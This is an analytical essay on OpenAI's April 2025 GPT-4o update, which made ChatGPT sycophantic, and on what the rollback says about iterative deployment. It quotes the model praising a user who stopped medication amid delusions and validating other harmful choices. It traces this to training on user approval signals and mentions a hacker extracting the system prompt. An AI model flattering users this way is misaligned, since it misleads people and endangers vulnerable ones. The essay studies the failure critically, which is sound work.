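# What the April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update and rollback show about iterative deployment

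## Iterative deployment and how ChatGPT was updated

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems early and often, and correcting them based on how they behave in real use. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, considers it one of its main ways of making AI safe. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and the new version flattered and agreed with users too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, through praise, agreement or validation, at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

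OpenAI noticed the fault and undid it in less than a week, which can be read as vindicating iterative deployment. But by then, a change that nobody had tested for flattery had reached hundreds of millions of people. The dispute is over which fact should count for more when a company decides how often to change such a widely used system.

### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI explained its reasoning in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and that ideas that look right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. It therefore wanted to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It also argued that gradual deployment would give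 people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, for example by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* linked iterative deployment to a view of how AI develops. If AGI arrived in one sudden leap, it argued, developers could only practise for that moment and should treat even weak systems with more care than they seem to need. But OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that this view also suits the company's commercial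 strategy. That is a reason to check the argument against cases, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the point at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. He said the company learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". In the same interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a mistake that is trivial for almost every user can still seriously harm a small fraction of them, and a small fraction of 500 million can be many people.

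The history of the policy is disputed. OpenAI's 2025 statement gave GPT-2, a text-generating model from February 2019, as the example of its older, more cautious approach, because the company had at first held the model back. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting that history, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, he argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and so was already practising iterative deployment. OpenAI has since softened the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an original version that called such caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current version uses "outsized" instead and adds that OpenAI "initially" withheld the model. Brundage's point matters for the April case because a developer can release in steps without giving every step to everyone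 at once.

Altman (2026) gave the latest general statement of the policy in *Our principles*, dated 26 April 2026. He called the worry over GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also wrote that OpenAI did not mean iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

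Such brakes appeared later in the year. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In August the company slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Altman later told Axios he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the pace from then on (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

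These exceptions all concern dangerous abilities. Changes to a chatbot's manner continued as before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five adjustments to the tone or style of its everyday chat models between January and May 2026.

### The case for fewer releases and longer tests

The alternative policy is to release less often, in larger steps, and to test each version for longer, so that users are not the ones who discover the faults. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) points out that iterative development in ordinary software assumes the product regularly reaches users. The more harm a technology can do, the stronger the case for finding its risks before release, as developers already do in robotics. Frequent release also makes testing harder. OpenAI acknowledged this in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks, writing that "more frequent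 deployments require scalable evaluations". The Decoder explained that in practice this meant automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

Longer testing has limits too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) analyzes them mathematically in terms of the "missing mass", the total probability of all the kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. A classic way to estimate it, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 test conversations turn up five kinds of failure once each, the estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, 500 million conversations would include about 250,000 failures of kinds that no tester had seen.

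This argument works well for rare faults but poorly for common ones. If a model flatters people in one conversation out of ten, there is only about a 0.003% chance that a hundred independent test conversations will contain no example. Testers wouldn't need extra months to find the flattery, but they would need to score the replies for it.

Developers can also take a middle course between the two policies. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that offline evaluation, meaning tests on fixed prompts before real users see a model, cannot fully predict live behaviour. As remedies, it describes shadow deployment, in which the new version answers real requests but only the engineers see its answers, and canary release, in which a small fraction of users gets the new version and engineers compare the results before releasing it more widely. The *International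 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists staged release to limited groups among the ways to reduce risk. Stricter checks delay good updates along with bad ones, so *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests making checks strict where a system can do much damage and looser elsewhere.

How often to update is then a choice. A newly trained model may not be better than the one in use, so *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) sets a limit on total risk over several periods and chooses all the release dates together. Its schedules produced more value within the estimated risk limit than updating at regular intervals.

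### Five conditions

Frequent, reversible releases keep harm low only under certain conditions. A fast rollback (replacing a faulty version with an earlier one) meets only one of them.

1. The step is small, so that each version behaves much like the one before. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure:

   $$D = P\big(\text{old}(x) \neq \text{new}(x)\big)$$

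Here x is a request drawn at random from a range of requests, and old(x) and new(x) are the types of outcome the earlier and later versions produce for it, such as answering or declining to answer. D is the probability that these two types differ. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes in what an answer contains. A frank reply and a flattering one both count as answers, so a model could become sycophantic on every request while D stayed at zero. Averages can also mislead, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which updates made particular cases worse while overall performance rose.

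2. Someone notices a fault quickly. People complain about a chatbot that crashes, but a person who enjoys the flattery has little reason to report it.

3. Reversal is quick and complete. The old version has to be available, and no effect of the new one should outlast it. Chris Anderson, who interviewed Altman at TED, told him that the safety record mattered less than having the means to shut things down quickly. Altman agreed that this was important.

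4. Harm before the reversal is small, or people can repair it. An embarrassing poem costs nobody much. Bad advice on which someone has already acted is another matter, and putting back the old model does not undo it.

5. The lesson carries over to later releases. If it does not, the users who met the fault have paid for the repair of a single version. OpenAI's March 2025 statement was guarded on this point: OpenAI described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods.

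### How a model changes under the same name

OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's GPT-4o several times while keeping the same name for users. It described the procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large amount of text, then use post-training to shape how it behaves as an assistant. The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and the training process scores them. The process then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

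These scores are the reward signals. Among the things OpenAI takes into account are whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. In the simplest picture the total reward for a reply y to a prompt x is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x,y)$$

Each r<sub>i</sub> is one signal and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight. OpenAI did not disclose its formula or weights, but the sum helps explain why adding a signal can have side effects. If the existing weights add up to 1 and engineers add a signal with a weight of 0.25, the old signals' share of the total weight falls from 100% to 80%. Any old signal that restrained the model then has less relative influence, even though its own weight is unchanged.

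User approval also trains the model, so the feedback loop is tighter than the phrase "learning from real use" suggests. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) examines a related case, in which developers train each new model on material that users of its predecessor have in effect selected. This selection acts as an "opaque reward function" that no engineer wrote down and that may conflict with the safety training.

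One release also contains many changes. OpenAI teams often test minor adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it before launch. So the model can change a lot even when releases are close together. After the April update, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

OpenAI can change a model's behavior more quickly, without training, by editing its system prompt. This is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and staff can rewrite it at any time. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI changed only these instructions so that GPT-4o would call its image generator when users asked for a picture. On 22 January 2026 it did the same to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational by default.

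Outsiders have trouble following how ChatGPT is updated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it, such as the system prompt or safety filters, and from differences between the chatbot and the version that developers use. It scored nine AI companies on public information about such changes. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points; the average was 16.4. But none of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's safety documents.

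### The five updates before April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and says it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. The *Model Release Notes* describe them as follows.

| Date | Days since the previous update | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | – | Users tend to prefer the new version |
| 3 September 2024 | 22 | Better at using uploaded files and at updating its memory of conversations |
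| 20 November 2024 | 78 | For paying users: more natural writing, suited to its audience; better with uploaded files |
| 29 January 2025 | 70 | Knowledge extended from November 2023 to June 2024; better with images, mathematics and science; more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | 57 | Better at detailed instructions and code; better grasp of what users mean; more concise, with fewer emoji |

In the August entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the replies differed, but that measuring and describing such changes in detail was "an ongoing area of research in itself". It did report that experiments and users' comments favoured the new version. A developer that knows people prefer a new version, but not exactly how it differs, cannot easily tell whether the change is small.

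Later entries are more specific and mostly describe skills. They also describe some changes in style, such as more emoji in the January version and fewer in the March version. None of the five entries mentions flattery or a tendency to agree.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the March announcement frustrating. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025), he noted that OpenAI had provided only a single tweet as release notes for what seemed a significant upgrade, although its help pages now carry a longer entry under that date. Developers could use the same model through the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which always pointed to the newest version. Willison thought it was risky to build software on a model that tended "to change without warning", and welcomed OpenAI's plan to bring the March improvements to a model with a fixed date. Four weeks later, OpenAI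 replaced the March version in ChatGPT, but it began restoring that version before the end of April.

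## The record of events, 24 April to 2 May 2025

OpenAI began giving the April version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday 25 April, according to its account of 2 May. Altman announced it on X on Friday: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality." BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* put the upgrade late that day, so some people probably used the new version for most of a day before the announcement.

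OpenAI gave few details of the update in its release notes for 25 April. It said it had improved the model's problem-solving in science and mathematics and the way the model chose what to remember about users. It had also made "subtle changes" to the model's replies, meant to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards "productive outcomes". Nothing in the notes suggested that the model would praise users more. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI published no new test scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

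Neowin also quoted Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, as saying this was the fastest update the company had shipped for the main GPT-4o line. It came 29 days after the March version, but the gap between the August and September 2024 updates was only 22 days, so McLaughlin may have meant how quickly the update was built.

OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the change proactively, because it expected "a fairly subtle update", and that its release notes had said too little. Users who found ChatGPT oddly enthusiastic that weekend had no official account of the change to compare it with, which made the fault harder to recognise.

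The complaints began at once, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (glazing is slang for heaping on praise) and had promised a fix (*OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, The Decoder, 2025). Over the weekend the complaints spread across X and Reddit. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in November 2023, and Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, joined in.

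### What ChatGPT told people

The most troubling examples involved stopping medication. CNN reported that when one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking theirs and had been through a spiritual awakening, it replied "I am so proud of you" and said it honoured their journey. A critical account on X tried a more extreme prompt, in which the speaker had stopped their medication and left their family because they believed relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. According to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT praised the speaker's strength and courage and wrote, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

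Other examples were comic. A user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" and that the choice was not wrong, "just revealing". Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it "has potential". A third asked about their own IQ in a badly misspelled message, and ChatGPT estimated their IQ at 130 to 145.

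Many of these prompts were written to see how far the model would go, and people share the most absurd answers. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or personal settings that shaped the reply. The examples therefore cannot show how often the April version flattered people, or how many of those people were in real trouble. They do show that very different prompts could produce the same fault. OpenAI confirmed the fault and described it more broadly than most of the jokes had, saying the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

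Ordinary use produced milder cases, which may better show how easily people could miss the problem. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune reporter described asking ChatGPT for comments on an outline and being told that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admitted that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

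### The patch and the rollback

OpenAI says it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and that by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not behaving as it wanted. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company decided that day to return to the March version, known internally as GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which implied that the March version had some of the same fault. He promised some fixes that day and more during the week.

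The first fix came late on Sunday night, when OpenAI changed the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal the wording before and after. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the differences:

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| How to treat the user | Adapt to their tone and preferences; "try to match the user's vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly" |
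| Manner | Natural conversation, with "genuine curiosity" | Direct and professional, with "grounded honesty" |
| Flattery | No instruction in the passage | "Avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |

On Monday McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found "an antidote". Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the old prompt's line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the problem. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new instructions were a stopgap until the old model was back.

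The rollback shows an advantage of reversible releases. OpenAI could begin to undo the update before it understood what had gone wrong, because it only needed to know that the previous version behaved better.

A prompt is much quicker to change than a model because it is only text. Staff can replace it centrally, and conversations can start using the new wording within minutes. A model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, held in the memory of the machines that run it. Returning to the March version required no new training, but swapping versions still means loading different weights onto many machines while people use the service, and moving traffic across without overloading any of them. OpenAI did not describe its procedure in detail, saying only that it had spread the work over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

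Changing the system prompt is the faster remedy, but also the weaker one. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and a prompt cannot simply switch it off. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that an instruction against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also considered system prompts too blunt for something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

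It is unclear how much the patch helped, because neither McLaughlin nor OpenAI gave a measurement. On the Monday after the patch, McLaughlin claimed only that the model "should be slightly better". OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had made the change to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly".

On Monday 28 April the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the rollback began that night, starting with free users. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped to finish rolling it back for paying users later that day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

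Late on Tuesday OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which confirmed the reversal and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison found the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account on Friday 2 May, a full week after the release had reached everyone. Willison was much happier with this one, and in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* he compared it to a good report on a service outage.

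### How long the response took

OpenAI has given dates but few exact times, so its response can be timed only to within about a day. The intervals below start when OpenAI completed the release, at some point on Friday 25 April.

| Step | When | Time since full release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to restore the March version | By Sunday 27 April | About 2 days |
| First mitigation: new system prompt | Late Sunday night | 2 to 3 days |
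| Start of the rollback | Monday night, 28 April | 3 to 4 days |
| End of the rollback | Late Tuesday, 29 April | 4 to 5 days |

People who received the April version on Thursday had it for up to a day longer.

The rollback took up only about one day of the episode. OpenAI spent longer, mostly over a weekend, establishing that it had a problem and deciding what to do. Altman had acknowledged the excessive praise by Saturday, but the first mitigation, a new prompt, arrived only late on Sunday night. Writing and checking new instructions takes some time, and a hasty edit can cause other problems, but the mechanics of changing a prompt explain little of the delay. Faster rollback machinery would have shortened the episode by at most a day, while an earlier decision could have shortened it by two.

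### How many people it reached

OpenAI's post of 29 April repeated Altman's figure of 500 million weekly users. Since the episode lasted less than a week, that is a reasonable upper limit on the number of people who could have used the April version. But the figure counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day, so it doesn't measure how much exposure each person had.

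A better unit is the user-day, meaning one person using the version on one day. The number of user-days on which the fault appeared is

$$E = A \times T \times s \times f$$

where A is the number of people using ChatGPT on an average day, T is the number of days, s is the share of them using GPT-4o, and f is the share of those user-days on which the model actually flattered or agreed to excess. T was about four, from Friday to Monday, ignoring the partial days at either end.

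The weekly figure of 500 million people puts A between about 71 million, if each person used ChatGPT on just one day a week, and 500 million, if all of them used it every day. In an antitrust case, Google estimated that 160 million people a day used ChatGPT in March 2025, according to Nerdschalk's *Google Reveals Gemini AI Has 350 Million Monthly Users Amid Court Testimony* (2025). This is a competitor's estimate, and it is lower than the "hundreds of millions of users a day" that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention.

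| Assumption about daily use | Users per day | User-days in four days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone came once a week | 71 million | 286 million |
| Google's estimate | 160 million | 640 million |
| Everyone came every day | 500 million | 2 billion |

These totals cover all of ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the default, but paying users could choose other models, and free users moved to a smaller one when they reached their limit. OpenAI has not published s for those days, nor has it published f. Many people wanted a recipe or a piece of code, and for them an extra compliment hardly mattered. OpenAI said that use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" was higher than a year earlier, but it gave no number.

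Even so, the rough totals show that three days can be quick for an engineering team and still be a long time at this scale. On Google's figure, about 480 million of the 640 million user-days fell between Friday and Sunday, before the new prompt could have had much effect. If replies led to serious trouble on only one user-day in a million, that would have happened about 480 times by then. That rate is an illustration, since nobody has published a real one.

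### Who noticed first

Users were the first to report the flattery publicly. OpenAI's account of its two days of monitoring mentions "internal signals" as well as user feedback, but does not identify any signal that revealed the flattery before users complained. In its first post, the company thanked "everyone who's spoken up". Its staff may have seen the problem in their own data at the same time, but OpenAI has published no evidence of this.

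Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Those searches would probably have missed a person whom the April version had encouraged in a delusion, and that person might not have complained either.

The public noticed the problem partly because the flattery was so clumsy. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to be more skilful at it and harder to catch. If he is right, how quickly users noticed the fault in April is a poor guide to how quickly they would notice a subtler one.

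*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) supports that concern. The study analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The study's monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, but GPT-4o's behaviour was not widely debated in public until the April 2025 update.

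The method was applied in hindsight, and Reddit's users are not typical of ChatGPT users in general. Attachment to a chatbot is also different from being flattered by one. But the contrast suggests that users are good at noticing abrupt changes and much worse at noticing gradual ones, even when the evidence accumulates in their own posts.

OpenAI also had private warnings. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Before the April version went out to everyone, some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

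## Insider accounts of how the update was built and approved

Two accounts describe what happened inside OpenAI before the launch. One is OpenAI's own post of 2 May 2025, and the other is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, published that November. Neither is neutral. OpenAI had worried users to reassure and could choose what to disclose, but it admitted failings that outsiders could not have proved at the time, and a company has little reason to invent those. The Times spoke to people whom OpenAI did not control, but some of them were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how close they were to the decision. The people interviewed were also recalling events about half a year later, when they already knew how the update had turned out.

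### What went into the update

OpenAI says the April version combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve performance in science and coding as well as less definite traits such as intuition.

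The most discussed change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, had long wondered who regularly clicks it. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he suspected that it favours replies designed to keep people engaged. He also inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model, a system that predicts how a person would rate a reply. Such models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a person has chosen the better one. A thumbs-up rates only one reply, and the person who clicks it may never have seen a franker reply to compare it with.

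OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal was. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Lambert pointed out that memory is very hard to test, because engineers would have to invent test users with a realistic range of histories.

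Changes that are each too small to make a model sycophantic can do so together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank reply normally beats a flattering one by 0.10 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.04 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank reply still leads by 0.06, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.02 and training starts to favour flattery. Engineers could therefore test each change separately, find nothing wrong and still end up with a sycophantic model. However, OpenAI also tested the combined model, so this explains how the fault could arise but not why OpenAI released the model with it.

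It is less clear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it already used to teach its models. Three days later it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on this feedback. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI had never trained on the ratings this way before, which surprised him because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings another way, such as to choose training examples.

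OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on user preferences before. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using them in later updates. The thumbs signal therefore seems to have increased OpenAI's existing reliance on user preferences. This fits Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the investigation after the launch, in which OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

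### The checks before launch

The April version went through four kinds of check. The table combines the two accounts.

| Check | What it looked for | Result for the April version | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill in mathematics and coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | In effect, since weaker candidates dropped out |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | Yes |
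| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | In effect, since it picked the winner |
| Expert hands-on testing | Whether replies felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | "Slightly off" | Not by itself |

OpenAI says its offline evaluations looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. It later admitted they were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy. A model that has become much too warm can still do well on a personality test that rewards warmth.

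The safety evaluations had the clearest power to block a release, but most of them tested whether the model would refuse harmful requests from malicious users. A sycophantic reply does harm by agreeing with the user, who may have no bad intentions. OpenAI was also working on tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, which are closer to sycophancy, but it used them mainly to track progress and did not let them block a launch directly.

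The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary users, but one of its measures, thumbs ratings, was also one of the things OpenAI had trained the model to obtain. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, the test would have counted that as an improvement, because it could show whether users liked the new version but not why.

Choosing the winner by user approval can also favour flattery, even if nobody intends it. Suppose there are five candidates, and each one's approval score is the sum of its real quality and its tendency to flatter:

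$$S = q + f$$

If q and f vary independently and by the same amount, the highest-scoring candidate will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, and better by the same amount. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the candidates differ.) So there is some reason to choose it, but half of its lead comes from flattery, and you can't tell that from the score alone.

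The measure of daily return had another limitation. In a July 2025 episode of the OpenAI Podcast (2025) with Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the company said it does not optimise for time spent and cares about long-term retention, such as whether someone comes back three months later. Only 29 days separated the March and April versions, so a test of the April version could hardly have measured three-month retention.

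### The decision to launch

The hands-on testing produced the only bad result. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, ran what OpenAI calls the "vibe check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a member of the team said that HH, the internal name for the April version, felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user in over-the-top language. In their account, HH had already done better than the other versions in the A/B test before this check.

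OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It is not publicly known who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but do not say who gave final approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed the approval process and the person accountable for it among its open questions.

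Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on testers. Lambert was more sympathetic, estimating that a release like this involves roughly a hundred or more signals, nearly all of which looked good. Odd behaviour is common in new models, and testers often struggle to tell what is wrong, or whether anything is. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

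The weight that the testers' warning deserved depends on how often they raised false alarms. If 10 of 100 candidate models had a serious fault, and testers felt uneasy about 9 of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones, only a quarter of their warnings would be correct. OpenAI has not published the real figures. Hindsight also makes the April 2025 warning look more decisive than it may have seemed then, because neither account includes any warnings about versions that turned out fine.

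Even a warning that is usually wrong can justify a closer look. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and safety, argued that OpenAI should at least have found out why the model felt wrong before deciding to launch. He would go further and give the testers something close to a veto, so that anyone who wanted to release the model would have to persuade them first. His less demanding proposal, to investigate before deciding, is hard to dispute. According to the Times, staff had a specific complaint about excessive validation. They could have checked it by scoring a few hundred replies from the new model and the March version for flattery.

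### The missing test

OpenAI wrote that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It had research projects on related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on them emotionally, but had not yet made them part of its release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company had already begun work on sycophancy tests and decided after the rollback to speed it up.

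OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly forbade sycophancy. Fortune quoted its warning that sycophancy "erodes trust", and Georgetown Law quoted its instruction that the model act as a "firm sounding board" when people want criticism of their work. A researcher had also written about the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and the AI company Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Some experts told the Times they were astonished that OpenAI had no such test.

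It is less certain that Anthropic's test would have caught this fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Such a test can catch a model that changes its political opinions to suit the user, but it does not directly measure whether a model calls a poor business idea brilliant. A later benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures excessive validation of the image people want to have of themselves, which is much closer to what went wrong in April.

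Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, raised a similar doubt. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but asked what they would have shown. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than adding the right test. He had already told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

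Mowshowitz thought OpenAI looked for particular faults it had already decided to measure and neglected others that might be just as worrying. He wanted a test for every rule in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly break, and a serious effort to imagine failures that no rule yet covers. Adding only a sycophancy test would leave OpenAI exposed to other faults it had no test for.

### Where the accounts differ

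The most important disagreement is about what the testers noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In their account, this happened before the launch.

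In OpenAI's version, the testers sensed that something was wrong but had not identified it, so the company could say that it lacked a measurement. If the Times is right, some OpenAI specialists had identified the fault and were discussing it in writing, which makes the launch much harder to excuse.

The two versions may not fully contradict each other. OpenAI's phrase "explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" could refer to a formal test report, separate from the Slack conversation. OpenAI's post also says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But a reader of the post would not guess that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a channel about the problem. If the Times has the timing right, OpenAI's sentence about testing is misleading, even if literally true.

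Three employees agreeing on something as concrete as a Slack channel is fairly good evidence that it existed. Its date is less certain, because people can easily misremember the order of events after several months. The messages would settle the matter, and officials may now be able to obtain them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects.

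The accounts also describe the A/B test differently. OpenAI's post says that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but doesn't say what they showed for this update. Four employees told the Times that users of HH were also more likely to come back every day, a result in which OpenAI had a commercial interest.

### Fast releases or poor tests

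OpenAI could have spent six months on the April version and still launched it if it had run the same evaluations and given the same weight to users' approval. A longer A/B test might even have produced stronger evidence for the model. But a sycophancy test would not have needed months to find a fault this common, so OpenAI could have added one without giving up frequent releases.

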